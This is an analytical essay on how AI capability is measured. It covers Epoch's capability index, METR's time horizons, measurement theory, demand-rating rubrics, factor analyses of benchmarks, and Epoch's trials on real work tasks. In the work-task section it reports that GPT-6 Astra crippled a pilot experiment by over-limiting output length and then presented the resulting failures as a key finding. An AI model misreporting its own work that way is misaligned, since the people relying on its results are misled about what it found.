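Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked this against three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and tested how well each curve predicted the later models. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed a speed-up. For these three, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning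 line was two to three times as steep. The result also held when the researchers filled in the days between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. WeirdML showed no speed-up.

Sharper benchmarks alone can't fool Epoch's equation, because the slopes absorb them. But this relies on every benchmark having a curve of the same basic shape. Suppose one new model appears each year, with these results:

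| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 5% |
| Model C | 88% | 27% |
| Model D | not tested | 86% |

If both benchmarks follow the logistic curve, the new one has a slope about twice as steep as the old. The yearly steps are then 1, 1 and 1.4, so progress has sped up. If the new benchmark follows the complementary log-log curve instead, the steps are 1, 1 and 1, and progress has been steady. Both accounts reproduce all six scores exactly, but each has six free values, so no data remain to test one against the other.

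Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all share one curve. He notes that without that assumption we are left with something like *Mokken scaling*, which assumes only that scores rise with capability and gives only a ranking.

He also found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones, and about twice as steep when he turned off the regularisation. This data analysis is rough because the cut at 2024 was arbitrary, he looked up some release dates himself, and he used a version of the index that Epoch replaced in November 2026.

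The newer benchmarks lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis conjectures that these benchmarks shifted the scale towards those strengths, making the models seem to improve faster in general. Tasks that require success at many steps also tend to produce steep slopes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step chain 37% of the time, but at 98% per step it completes the chain only 13% of the time.

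He extends the idea to Epoch's cross-checks. The only old benchmark in the mathematics index has a slope 30–40% lower than the others. METR's easiest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are mostly very short software actions, and models began to improve faster at about the point where they moved on to longer tasks. On his view, the three measures agree because they share a fault. WeirdML doesn't show the effect, which fits this view because it is a single benchmark with a low slope.

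Lewis concedes that the argument amounts to "affirming the consequent". We would see steeper slopes if the scale had turned, but also if the new benchmarks were sharper and Epoch's equation had allowed for it correctly. Many older benchmarks may also have low estimated slopes because most tested models score near the maximum. WeirdML doesn't settle the matter, since Epoch AI has its own explanation for it. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on, and there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

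So far, Epoch has good evidence of a speed-up on its own scale, mainly in programming and mathematics. Lewis has shown that the benchmarks changed at about the same time, but not that the change caused the speed-up. Refitting the index with only the older benchmarks would be a natural way to test this, but Lewis didn't try it because the data would become so sparse that a real speed-up might disappear too.

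### Is capability a quantity at all?

A more basic objection is that some attributes have an order but no distances. Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, and the Mohs scale puts topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but scratching doesn't show whether the two steps are equal. Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has complained for decades that psychologists assume traits such as intelligence have distances, build the assumption into their statistical models, and then report the distances as results.

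Whether this is a fault depends on what measurement is. *Understanding Measurement in Light of Its Origins* (Humphry, 2013) contrasts two answers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement in 1946 as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and the ECI meets that definition. For Michell, measuring means discovering the ratio between an amount of something and a unit of the same thing, so capability could be measured only if it came in amounts.

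In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to test whether something comes in amounts using only the order of the results in a table. Their theory of *conjoint measurement* doesn't require tying objects together or assuming a curve.

For example, in the previous section's table, Model 1 scored 50% on Benchmark X, and Model 2 scored 50% on the harder Benchmark Y. So the added difficulty of Y exactly cancels the improvement from Model 1 to Model 2. Model 2 scored 73% on X and Model 3 scored 73% on Y, so the same added difficulty also cancels the improvement from Model 2 to Model 3. The two improvements must therefore be equal, whatever the curve.

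This reasoning requires every score to depend only on capability minus difficulty, through one rising curve. Luce and Tukey derived conditions that such a table must meet, and the best known is *double cancellation*. Write s(1, Y) for Model 1's score on Y. If

s(1, Y) ≥ s(2, X) and s(2, Z) ≥ s(3, Y), then s(1, Z) ≥ s(3, X).

The first inequality means that C₁ − D_Y ≥ C₂ − D_X, and the second means that C₂ − D_Z ≥ C₃ − D_Y. Adding them cancels C₂ and D_Y and leaves C₁ − D_Z ≥ C₃ − D_X.

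Here is a table that fails:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 27% | 52% | 71% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Model 3 | 73% | 79% | 87% |

No capabilities and difficulties can produce this order of scores, under the logistic curve or any other increasing curve, because 52 is more than 50 and 80 is more than 79, but 71 is less than 73. The problem is easy to miss, since Model 3 scores highest on every benchmark and Z is the easiest benchmark for every model.

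Michell accepts that such conditions make the existence of amounts a testable hypothesis, but complains that psychologists seldom test it. The reply therefore works for Rasch's model if someone does the testing, but not for the ECI. Epoch's equation fits the failing table exactly, apart from rounding, with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 and slopes of 1, 0.6 and 0.5. Once benchmarks can have different slopes, the move from X to Y no longer has the same effect on every model, and the spacing again depends on the assumed curve. Passing the test wouldn't rule out the ratio version of Rasch's model either, since 1, 2.7 and 7.4 put every result in the same order as 0, 1 and 2.

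Lewis also discusses Michell's point about a test on which each model solves every task up to its level and none above. A model that solved the ten easiest tasks would beat one that solved nine, but the results wouldn't show by how much. The distances on Epoch's scale therefore come from models' inconsistency, such as solving 73% of a set of tasks rather than all or none. It seems odd that a better test would lose these distances. Lewis answers that all-or-nothing tasks carry less information than tasks on which the chance of success rises gradually with ability, so the all-or-nothing test may not be better. But he grants that this answer works only if the inconsistency carries information about ability and isn't merely noise.

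Physicists got their quantities by finding laws that connect one quantity with another and designing instruments around those laws. They never used axioms that set conditions on tables, and Humphry thinks such conditions are the wrong way to look for quantities. He expects psychological quantities, if there are any, to become measurable through their relations to physical ones.

### Statements that survive a change of scale

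If two models were tested on the same benchmarks and one scored higher on all of them, that model ranks higher whichever rising curve is used. The order is less certain when each model wins on some benchmarks, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did. A different curve or mix of benchmarks might then reverse a two-point lead.

Stretching the scale also leaves time lags unchanged. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, the staff page of the statistician who leads work on the index, lists a finding that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. This lag is the time between the dates on which the two groups reached the same level. Stretching the scale changes the score assigned to that level for both groups, but not the dates.

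The claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another depends on the choice of both zero and spacing. The earlier claim that Fable 5.2 is 2.2 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is depends on the spacing. A different curve would give a different ratio, although its predictions for the next benchmark might be nearly the same. Whether progress is linear or exponential also depends on the spacing. If we replaced the ECI with a number that doubles every 5 ECI points, a steady gain of 14 points a year would become a sevenfold increase every year.

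The claim that progress sped up fails in the same way. If we count every point above the level of April 2024 as 8/15 of a point and adjust the equation to match, a rise of 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it becomes a straight line, and every predicted score stays the same. The new scale would be contrived, like a mechanics of gorces, and Epoch has good reason not to use it. But that reason is simplicity, while people who say that AI progress sped up in 2024 usually mean that something happened to the models.

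## Measuring difficulty without using the scores

Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the same scores it uses to rate the models. If evaluators could measure difficulty another way, much as the radar station measures a car's acceleration without a spring, they could check the equation against a value obtained without it.

Suppose a model tries four groups of tasks and solves 80%, 67%, 50% and 33% of them. With only these scores, the ECI equation would fit any results, because we can choose the four difficulties to match. But suppose someone has already timed skilled people, who need 5 minutes for a task in the first group, 20 in the second, 80 in the third and 320 in the fourth. If we assume that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the time rises, the first two scores determine the line, which correctly predicts the other two, so the equation passes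 the test. If the model had instead scored 33%, 80%, 50% and 67%, no falling line would have fitted, which would have shown that these times don't measure how hard the tasks are for the model.

Unlike a physicist with radar and a spring, an evaluator with these times has an independent value only for difficulty, because the capability still comes from the scores. The evaluator can use the times to test whether one number per model accounts for its results on both short and long tasks, much as a physicist can use repeated collisions to test whether a glider keeps the same mass. But this test can't show that the number represents anything beyond those results.

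### Timing people

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Their equation is

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon and α is a slope. The equation has the same form as Epoch's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The odds of success are (h/t)^α, so they are even when a task is as long as the horizon. In the example with four groups, h is 80 minutes and α is 0.5. Each model has its own slope here, whereas Epoch fits one for each benchmark.

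The horizon is always measured in human hours, meaning the time people take to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the common misreading that the horizon is how long an AI system can work by itself. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, made up of 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 5 research problems that count as eight hours each (METR, 2026). The research problems have no single right answer, so an AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

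To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally worked as fast as they could, with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used a value from an expert instead.

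Each AI system then tries every task six to eight times. The fit adjusts only h and α, so the 228 success rates for a single system leave 226 surplus constraints, whereas the ECI equation leaves none. That count somewhat overstates how strict the test is, because the tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks.

### What the curve gets right and wrong

Kwa and colleagues called the fit "fairly good", apart from a jump in success between tasks of under a minute and longer ones. But it is good only for average success over many tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the equation gives it about a 50% chance on each task of roughly that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the data. If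 every attempt were an independent draw at the predicted odds, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Something besides length therefore makes a task easy or hard for a given system.

Very short tasks cause a stranger problem, because failing them can lengthen a model's horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on these tasks, so the few that do occur force the whole curve to be shallower. When METR edited the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the edited results were strictly better.

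METR also tested about a dozen other ways of fitting the results by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the missing results. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. With a common slope, the model with the longer horizon has better odds of success at every task length. If the slopes were very different, the curves would cross, and one model could be better at short tasks and worse at long ones.

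Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they replaced the logarithm with a curve that only had to keep rising, and fitted its shape to the results. Their version predicted results on unseen families of tasks better on all twelve of their measures. The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes 3. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

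Epoch's method could not have revealed this flat stretch, because it would have assigned all those tasks about the same difficulty, and the fit would have looked fine. The stretch is visible only because someone had timed the tasks beforehand.

It has little effect on the models' ratings. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability with their more flexible version, the estimates lined up with the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. Each estimate depends on results at every task length, so one odd region barely changes it.

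Human time is a weaker measure of difficulty outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, but its data there were less robust. On questions about videos, METR's researchers found only a low correlation between human time and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

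Toby Ord gives a likely reason in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). AI systems fail at some simple spatial reasoning problems but quickly complete other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Such mismatches count against using human completion time to measure difficulty for every kind of work. They are also the best evidence that the success curve for software is a discovery, since the same procedure gave a different result when METR tried it on videos.

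### Reaching the top of the task set

Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and models could soon complete most of them. In February, METR (2026) reported that even its expanded set was nearly saturated. In May it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near the top, very few tasks remain to determine the curve. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose descriptions are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR, when asked, that it hadn't trained on any of them. Most of the drop came from leaving out the five research problems, which this model happened to be very good at.

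METR published a new version on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from the technology news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

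Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks, some of which should take people far longer than anything in the old set, though these lengths are estimates. Others require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that presumably takes a person less than a week. A single time horizon can't represent both results.

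Changing the tasks also changes what the horizon means. METR had already enlarged its task set once, in January 2026, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and judged the improvement "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated." That is a reasonable trade, but part of the drop comes from METR's choice of tasks.

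### Whose hours?

Critics of the time horizon object that a task's length depends on who does it. A mathematician may need ten minutes for a proof that would take a first-year student a month. METR acknowledges that the people it timed knew little about the projects, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired.

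How much this matters depends on how the two groups differ. If METR's engineers were ten times as fast at everything, every t and every h would be a tenth as large. The ratio h/t, the predicted success rates and the doubling time would all stay the same, but a horizon of one working week would become half a day.

Suppose instead that experts gain more on hard tasks. One group needs 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes for four tasks, and a more skilled group needs 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a model's horizon doubles four times on the first group's times, from 4 minutes to 64, it doubles only twice on the second's, from 2 to 8. The curve fits equally well in both cases, but it is twice as steep for the skilled group. So the rate of progress, which many people consider the reliable part of METR's chart, also depends on the people METR timed.

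Horizons may grow exponentially partly because of how human completion times increase with difficulty. Psychologists often assume that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by the same factor. If that holds for METR's tasks, steady improvement in models' ability would double the horizon at regular intervals.

Still, none of this makes the measurement circular. The time a stated group of professionals needs for a task is a fact about the task and that group, and METR can record it before any AI system attempts the task. The measurement depends on the group just as physicists who measured weight in hookes depended on one standard spring. It fails if the standard changes along the scale, for example because more skilled people did the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, raised this possibility but had no data to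 test it. The other variations in that reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Random error adds to this. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the largest values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. METR's rough correction would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

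Timing people is also expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes instead to estimate a task's difficulty from AI results and convert it into human time, using tasks whose human times are known. This may be a convenient way to express scores in hours, but the resulting times can't be used to test whether human time tracks AI difficulty, because they are calculated from AI difficulty.

### Rating what a task demands

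A teacher can often tell that an exam question is hard without timing anyone. *ADeLe* (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) turns such judgements into numbers. Lexin Zhou and colleagues circulated it in early 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

The ADeLe Team divides what a task can demand into 18 dimensions, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. For each dimension, several experts helped write a rubric that describes what a task at each level requires. A question about a rare reaction might get a high level for chemistry and a low one for reasoning. One dimension, Volume, represents the time a person would need, so it measures much the same thing as METR's timings of people.

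Nobody could rate many thousands of questions on 18 dimensions by hand, so a language model rates them from the question alone (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*). Evaluators then see how the tested model's success falls as the level rises on each dimension. This gives them a profile of 18 capabilities, which they can compare with the demands of a question the model has never seen.

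The team tested such predictions on 15 models. They used AUROC, which is the probability that the method gave better odds to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across the models, AUROC averaged about 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 on tasks that had played no part in building the predictor. On those unfamiliar tasks, it ranged from 0.73 for the smallest Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues report that their method beat predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

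The small drop on unseen tasks is the most impressive part of this. With 18 dimensions, a predictor could easily match results it had already seen. The team also says that the initial choice of dimensions matters little if evaluators then keep the ones that predict well, but that means using the scores to choose the dimensions. Neither the number of dimensions nor this selection easily explains success on unseen tasks. However, all 15 models predate the study's first version in March 2025, and the team wants new versions of the scales for the much stronger systems released since.

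In one respect, these demands are independent of how language models perform, because the rater sees no results. If every model suddenly failed all the easy questions, the ratings would stay the same and the predictions would be wrong. In Epoch's method, the same failures would raise the difficulty assigned to those questions.

But the rater is itself a language model and may share the blind spots of the models under test. If it misses the catch in a trick question, it will rate the question as easy, and other models will miss the catch too, so the error will at least show up as a bad prediction. The opposite error is worse because the prediction would come out right. A rater that does badly on a question might rate it as demanding for that reason, and similar models would do badly on it too. The ratings would then depend slightly on the performance they are supposed to explain.

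Written levels with examples leave less room for a rater's own weaknesses to affect its ratings, and evaluators could check whether they do. They could ask people to rate a sample of the questions, or use models from different companies as raters, and see whether each rater gives higher levels to the questions it can't answer itself. They could also have a language model rate the Volume of METR's tasks and compare its ratings with the measured times people took. If the ratings and times disagreed mainly on tasks the model fails, its own weaknesses would be the most likely explanation.

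### Fixing the features in advance

Voudouris and colleagues call it circular to infer difficulty from scores. They want evaluators to start from a theory of what makes a task hard, and they use a cup of tea to illustrate measuring without a theory. Suppose we want to know the tea's temperature but know nothing about thermal expansion. We collect eight indicators, including a piece of chocolate, your hand, my hand, and some glass tubes, each with one mark and an unknown liquid inside. We dip each indicator in the tea and note whether the liquid passed the mark, the chocolate melted or the person flinched. Five of the eight respond, so we report the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

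This number is somewhat informative, because hotter tea would set off more indicators. But a different set of indicators would have given a different number, and nobody could use 62.5% to predict whether a ninth would go off. Voudouris and colleagues think that a score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, has the same defects.

An item response model would improve on counting the tasks each AI system solves, because giving the same tasks to many systems would let us rank both the systems and the tasks. But to write a new task of a chosen difficulty, we would still need to know what property of the systems determines whether they solve it.

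In their account a capability is a disposition, a property that consists in what something would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile while it stands safely on a shelf, because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one varies the force and finds where it breaks. They write the general form as

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, given the features of the situation, π, and the properties of the system, θ. For the glass, v is breaking and π is the force of the blow.

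The proposed method has four steps. First, evaluators state which system they are measuring, since a bare language model and the same model with search tools and safety filters have different dispositions, just as a glass on its own breaks more easily than one in a padded box. Second, they propose which features of a task make it hard. Third, they decide how to measure those features before the system attempts any tasks. Finally, they vary the features systematically and record how the system's chance of success changes.

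In their example, they suggest that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem depends on the number of steps, digits and carries, all of which the evaluator sets when writing the problem. The example is hypothetical and has no results, so the figures here are invented to show how a test would work. Suppose a model solves 80% of additions with 20 digits and 20% of those with 40. The log-odds of success are 1.4 and −1.4. If they fall evenly with length, the model should solve about 50% of additions with 30 digits. A score of 90% would contradict this prediction.

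Suppose the model does score 50%, but solves nearly all the 30-digit sums without carrying, such as a long row of 2s added to a long row of 3s, and hardly any of the sums that carry at every digit. The theory that difficulty depends on length alone was then wrong, though an average over all the sums would not have revealed this. The evaluator can separate the two kinds of sum and try again, and the next model's results will show whether carrying matters in general.

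The weakness of this approach is that it needs a theory of what makes a task hard, which doesn't exist for most interesting work. Nobody can yet list the features that make a research question or a legal dispute hard for a language model. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this and call it the central scientific challenge. They point out that early researchers in thermometry made progress with mistaken theories of heat because they had stated their assumptions clearly enough to correct them.

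### Beyond what people can do

The three methods make different assumptions and fail in different places:

| Source of difficulty | Main assumption | Result that would count against it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | The people timed are equally able on easy and hard tasks | Success doesn't fall as human time rises, as with videos | Tasks nobody has finished and no expert can estimate |
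| Rated demands | The rater applies the rubric alike to tasks it can and can't do | Predictions for unseen tasks are no better than chance | Tasks the rater can't follow |
| Features set in advance | Someone has picked the features that matter | Tasks with equal features get very different success rates | Tasks whose difficulty nobody can describe |

Human time is the first of these measures to fail as problems get harder, because an unsolved problem has no solution time to record. METR already relies on estimates for its longest tasks. Rubrics work for problems a little harder than that, because a mathematician may be able to judge that an open problem needs several new ideas. Features can measure difficulty well beyond human ability where a computer can check the answers. For example, no one can multiply two 500-digit numbers in their head, but a program can write a thousand such problems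 and mark them.

Voudouris and colleagues also hope to predict performance on tasks that are too dangerous to set. Evaluators would test systems on harmless tasks with the same features and extend the curve, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it to breaking point. This works only if the curve keeps its shape outside the tested range, and METR's data give a reason for caution. An evaluator with only tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would have concluded that length hardly affects AI systems' performance, and would have been badly wrong about 5-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the curve shouldn't have another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, for tasks longer than the current ones.

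## Has the single-capability equation survived its tests?

The ECI equation gives each model a single capability that applies to all benchmarks, so it rules out many results that could easily have happened. If one model kept beating another in mathematics but losing to it in software, the results would contradict the equation unless the reversals were due to chance.

The equation also requires that the errors left over from the fit be unrelated across benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 6 points more than expected on one coding benchmark. If that was luck, it doesn't help us predict the model's next coding result. But if the model also scores higher than expected on the next four coding benchmarks, it has a particular strength in coding that a single capability score can't represent.

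The hardest test of the equation is predicting results that were not used to fit it, such as a third model's score on a benchmark that only two others have taken. Forecasting the index itself does not test the equation, which allows for both fast and slow progress. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Fable 5.2's score of 174 was higher than expected from the earlier trend for reasoning models, but this is evidence only against the trend.

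### One ability or several?

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested rival accounts of what underlies benchmark scores. They used results for more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. Fitting every question at once was impractical, so they repeatedly drew samples of questions from each benchmark, fitted six structures to them and averaged the results.

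The structure with one general ability is close to Epoch's equation, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. At the other extreme, each benchmark has its own ability, unrelated to the rest. Other structures combine the two ideas:

| Structure | Misfit to correlations (RMSEA) | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
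| Correlated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| General ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

RMSEA measures how far the correlations a structure implies are from the actual ones. Zero is a perfect fit, and psychologists commonly accept values up to about 0.06 or 0.08. The AUC, which the ADeLe team also used, is the chance that a structure gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here it is calculated on answers left out of the fit.

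A single general ability predicts results well by both measures. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raises the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. But the average distance between the predicted probability and the actual result falls only from 0.23 to 0.21.

More flexibility can also make predictions worse. The structure in the last row of the table fits the correlations best, but its AUC is only 0.77, probably because it fitted quirks of the sample. This is a good argument for a simple equation, and it depends on testing predictions as well as fit.

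The structure with unrelated abilities is harder to interpret because it reaches 0.95 without a general ability. It can do so only because the fit included other questions from the same benchmark. Without a general ability, it would have no basis for predicting results on a seventh benchmark, and it can't explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

None of the six structures passed completely. In each, the answers to some pairs of questions were more correlated than the abilities could explain. Hardy and colleagues also found that post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training, can raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another. Epoch's equation gives each model only one capability, so a change to a model must move all its expected scores in the same direction.

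The 4,000 models provide much less evidence than 4,000 unrelated ones would. Many are modified or merged copies of a few base models, and who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in rankings, more than its architecture did.

### Where a dominant factor can come from

Benchmark scores are highly correlated even across subjects that seem to have little in common, and an index like the ECI works only because of this. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests two explanations. AI companies may work on many subjects separately, for instance by buying training data for each, so that every new model improves in all of them at once. Or there may be an underlying factor, comparable to IQ in people.

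Statisticians often look for such a factor with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If this combination, called the first component, accounts for nearly all of the variation, one number describes the data well, but several unconnected causes may still have produced the data.

Suppose, in the earlier case of arithmetic and translation, that both skills rise every year but are unrelated among models of the same year. If the yearly rise produces nine times as much variance as the differences within a year, the two skills have a correlation of 0.9 across all the models, and the first component accounts for 95% of the variation. Among models of the same year, the correlation is still zero and no component stands out, so someone choosing between two new models could learn nothing about their translation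 from their arithmetic.

Some of Epoch AI's findings show that skills carry over between tasks to some extent, which counts against the idea that models progress separately in each subject. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, although their developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. On MirrorCode, a test in which models write large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones. Epoch is less sure that skills carry over to tasks far from a model's training, particularly when the answers are hard to check.

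### Does the general factor just measure size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in language models' scores appears to be a stand-in for their size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network. Similarly, if we analysed shoe sizes and vocabulary scores for a whole school, we would find one strong factor, age, because older children have bigger feet and bigger vocabularies.

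Kearns compared three kinds of equation on Open LLM Leaderboard results for the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The *latent factor model*, which psychologists use for human abilities, infers abilities from the scores without using model size. An *observational scaling law* reduces the scores to a few principal components, then uses a curve to predict performance on other tasks from those components. It does not account for errors in the scores. In Kearns's own *structured capabilities model*, size influences several capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error.

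The dominant factor disappeared once the equation included size as a separate variable. The structured model also did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the capabilities it estimated predicted performance on tasks outside the fit more accurately than the scaling law did.

This result is a serious problem for anyone who takes the first factor to be a general intelligence like the one psychologists infer in people. It is less of a problem for the ECI. If making a model bigger makes it more capable, a good capability score should rise with size, just as older children score higher on a good reading test. New small models also often beat old large ones, so an index that covers several years can't be measuring size alone.

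If two models of equal size differ in several independent ways, the single capability number in Epoch's equation cannot capture all of those differences. Epoch could not easily adopt Kearns's solution, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models.

Hardy and colleagues also found a close link between the general factor and model size, but they see it as a reason to trust the factor. For raw benchmark scores, the effect of size differed between groups of models by nearly as much as the average effect, which gave it a reliability of 0.53 out of 1. For the general factor, the reliability was 0.97. Kearns and Hardy's team agree that the factor is linked to size but disagree about whether this makes it a bad measure of capability, and the leaderboard data can't settle that disagreement.

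### Agreement with the time horizon

Agreement with an instrument of a different design would be better evidence. According to Epoch AI, the ECI was highly correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizon until METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. The two could have disagreed, because METR relies on human working times, mostly for software tasks, while the ECI uses no human times and includes a lot of mathematics.

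But the ECI and the time horizon both rose steadily for years, and any two series that do so will be correlated. The total number of AI models ever released would probably correlate with the ECI as well. A stricter test would compare how far each model is from the trend on the two measures. At Epoch's rough figure of 5 ECI points for each doubling of the horizon, a model 3 points above the trend for its release date should have a horizon about 1.5 times the trend's. If models above the trend on one measure were no more likely than others to be above it on the second, most of the correlation would come from both measures rising over time.

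The figure of 5 points is not very stable either. The ECI rises by 14 points a year, so the figure is about 4.2 using the 109-day doubling time from METR's old task set and 3.4 using the 89-day doubling time from the enlarged set.

The two instruments also have similar weaknesses. Both use many self-contained tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, and both include a lot of programming. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list easily graded tasks and training to the test among the reasons why benchmark scores can overstate what AI does in practice. If a company trains a model heavily on this style of task, the model's ECI and time horizon will both rise, even if it gets no better at anything else.

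### A tie on the index and a gap at work

To avoid this style of task, Epoch took tasks from its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

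The graders judged each piece of work against the requirements Epoch sets for its staff and recorded the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Hong and colleagues stress that this is still failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

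In November, Hong reported results for the next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models were roughly level on the ECI, as Mowshowitz (2026) also noted in the newsletter *AI #195*, so the equation gives them roughly the same expected score on any set of tasks. But on Epoch's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

A small difference in capability can't easily explain this. 82% is 0.9 higher than 65% in log-odds. If Fable 5.2 were really 2 ECI points ahead, the work tasks would need a slope of 0.45, more than twice that of ARC-AGI. But in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the work tasks despite ECIs of 169 and 166, which suggests a slope near zero. If the two rounds are comparable, no single slope fits both.

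Chance might explain the 17-point gap, though. Averaged over 11 tasks, it equals less than two complete tasks. Suppose a model's score on one task typically varies by 20 points between attempts. The gap between two equally good models over 11 tasks would then typically vary by about 8.5 points, and a gap of 17 or more would occur about one time in twenty. That makes the result suspicious, but it isn't enough reason to give up the equation.

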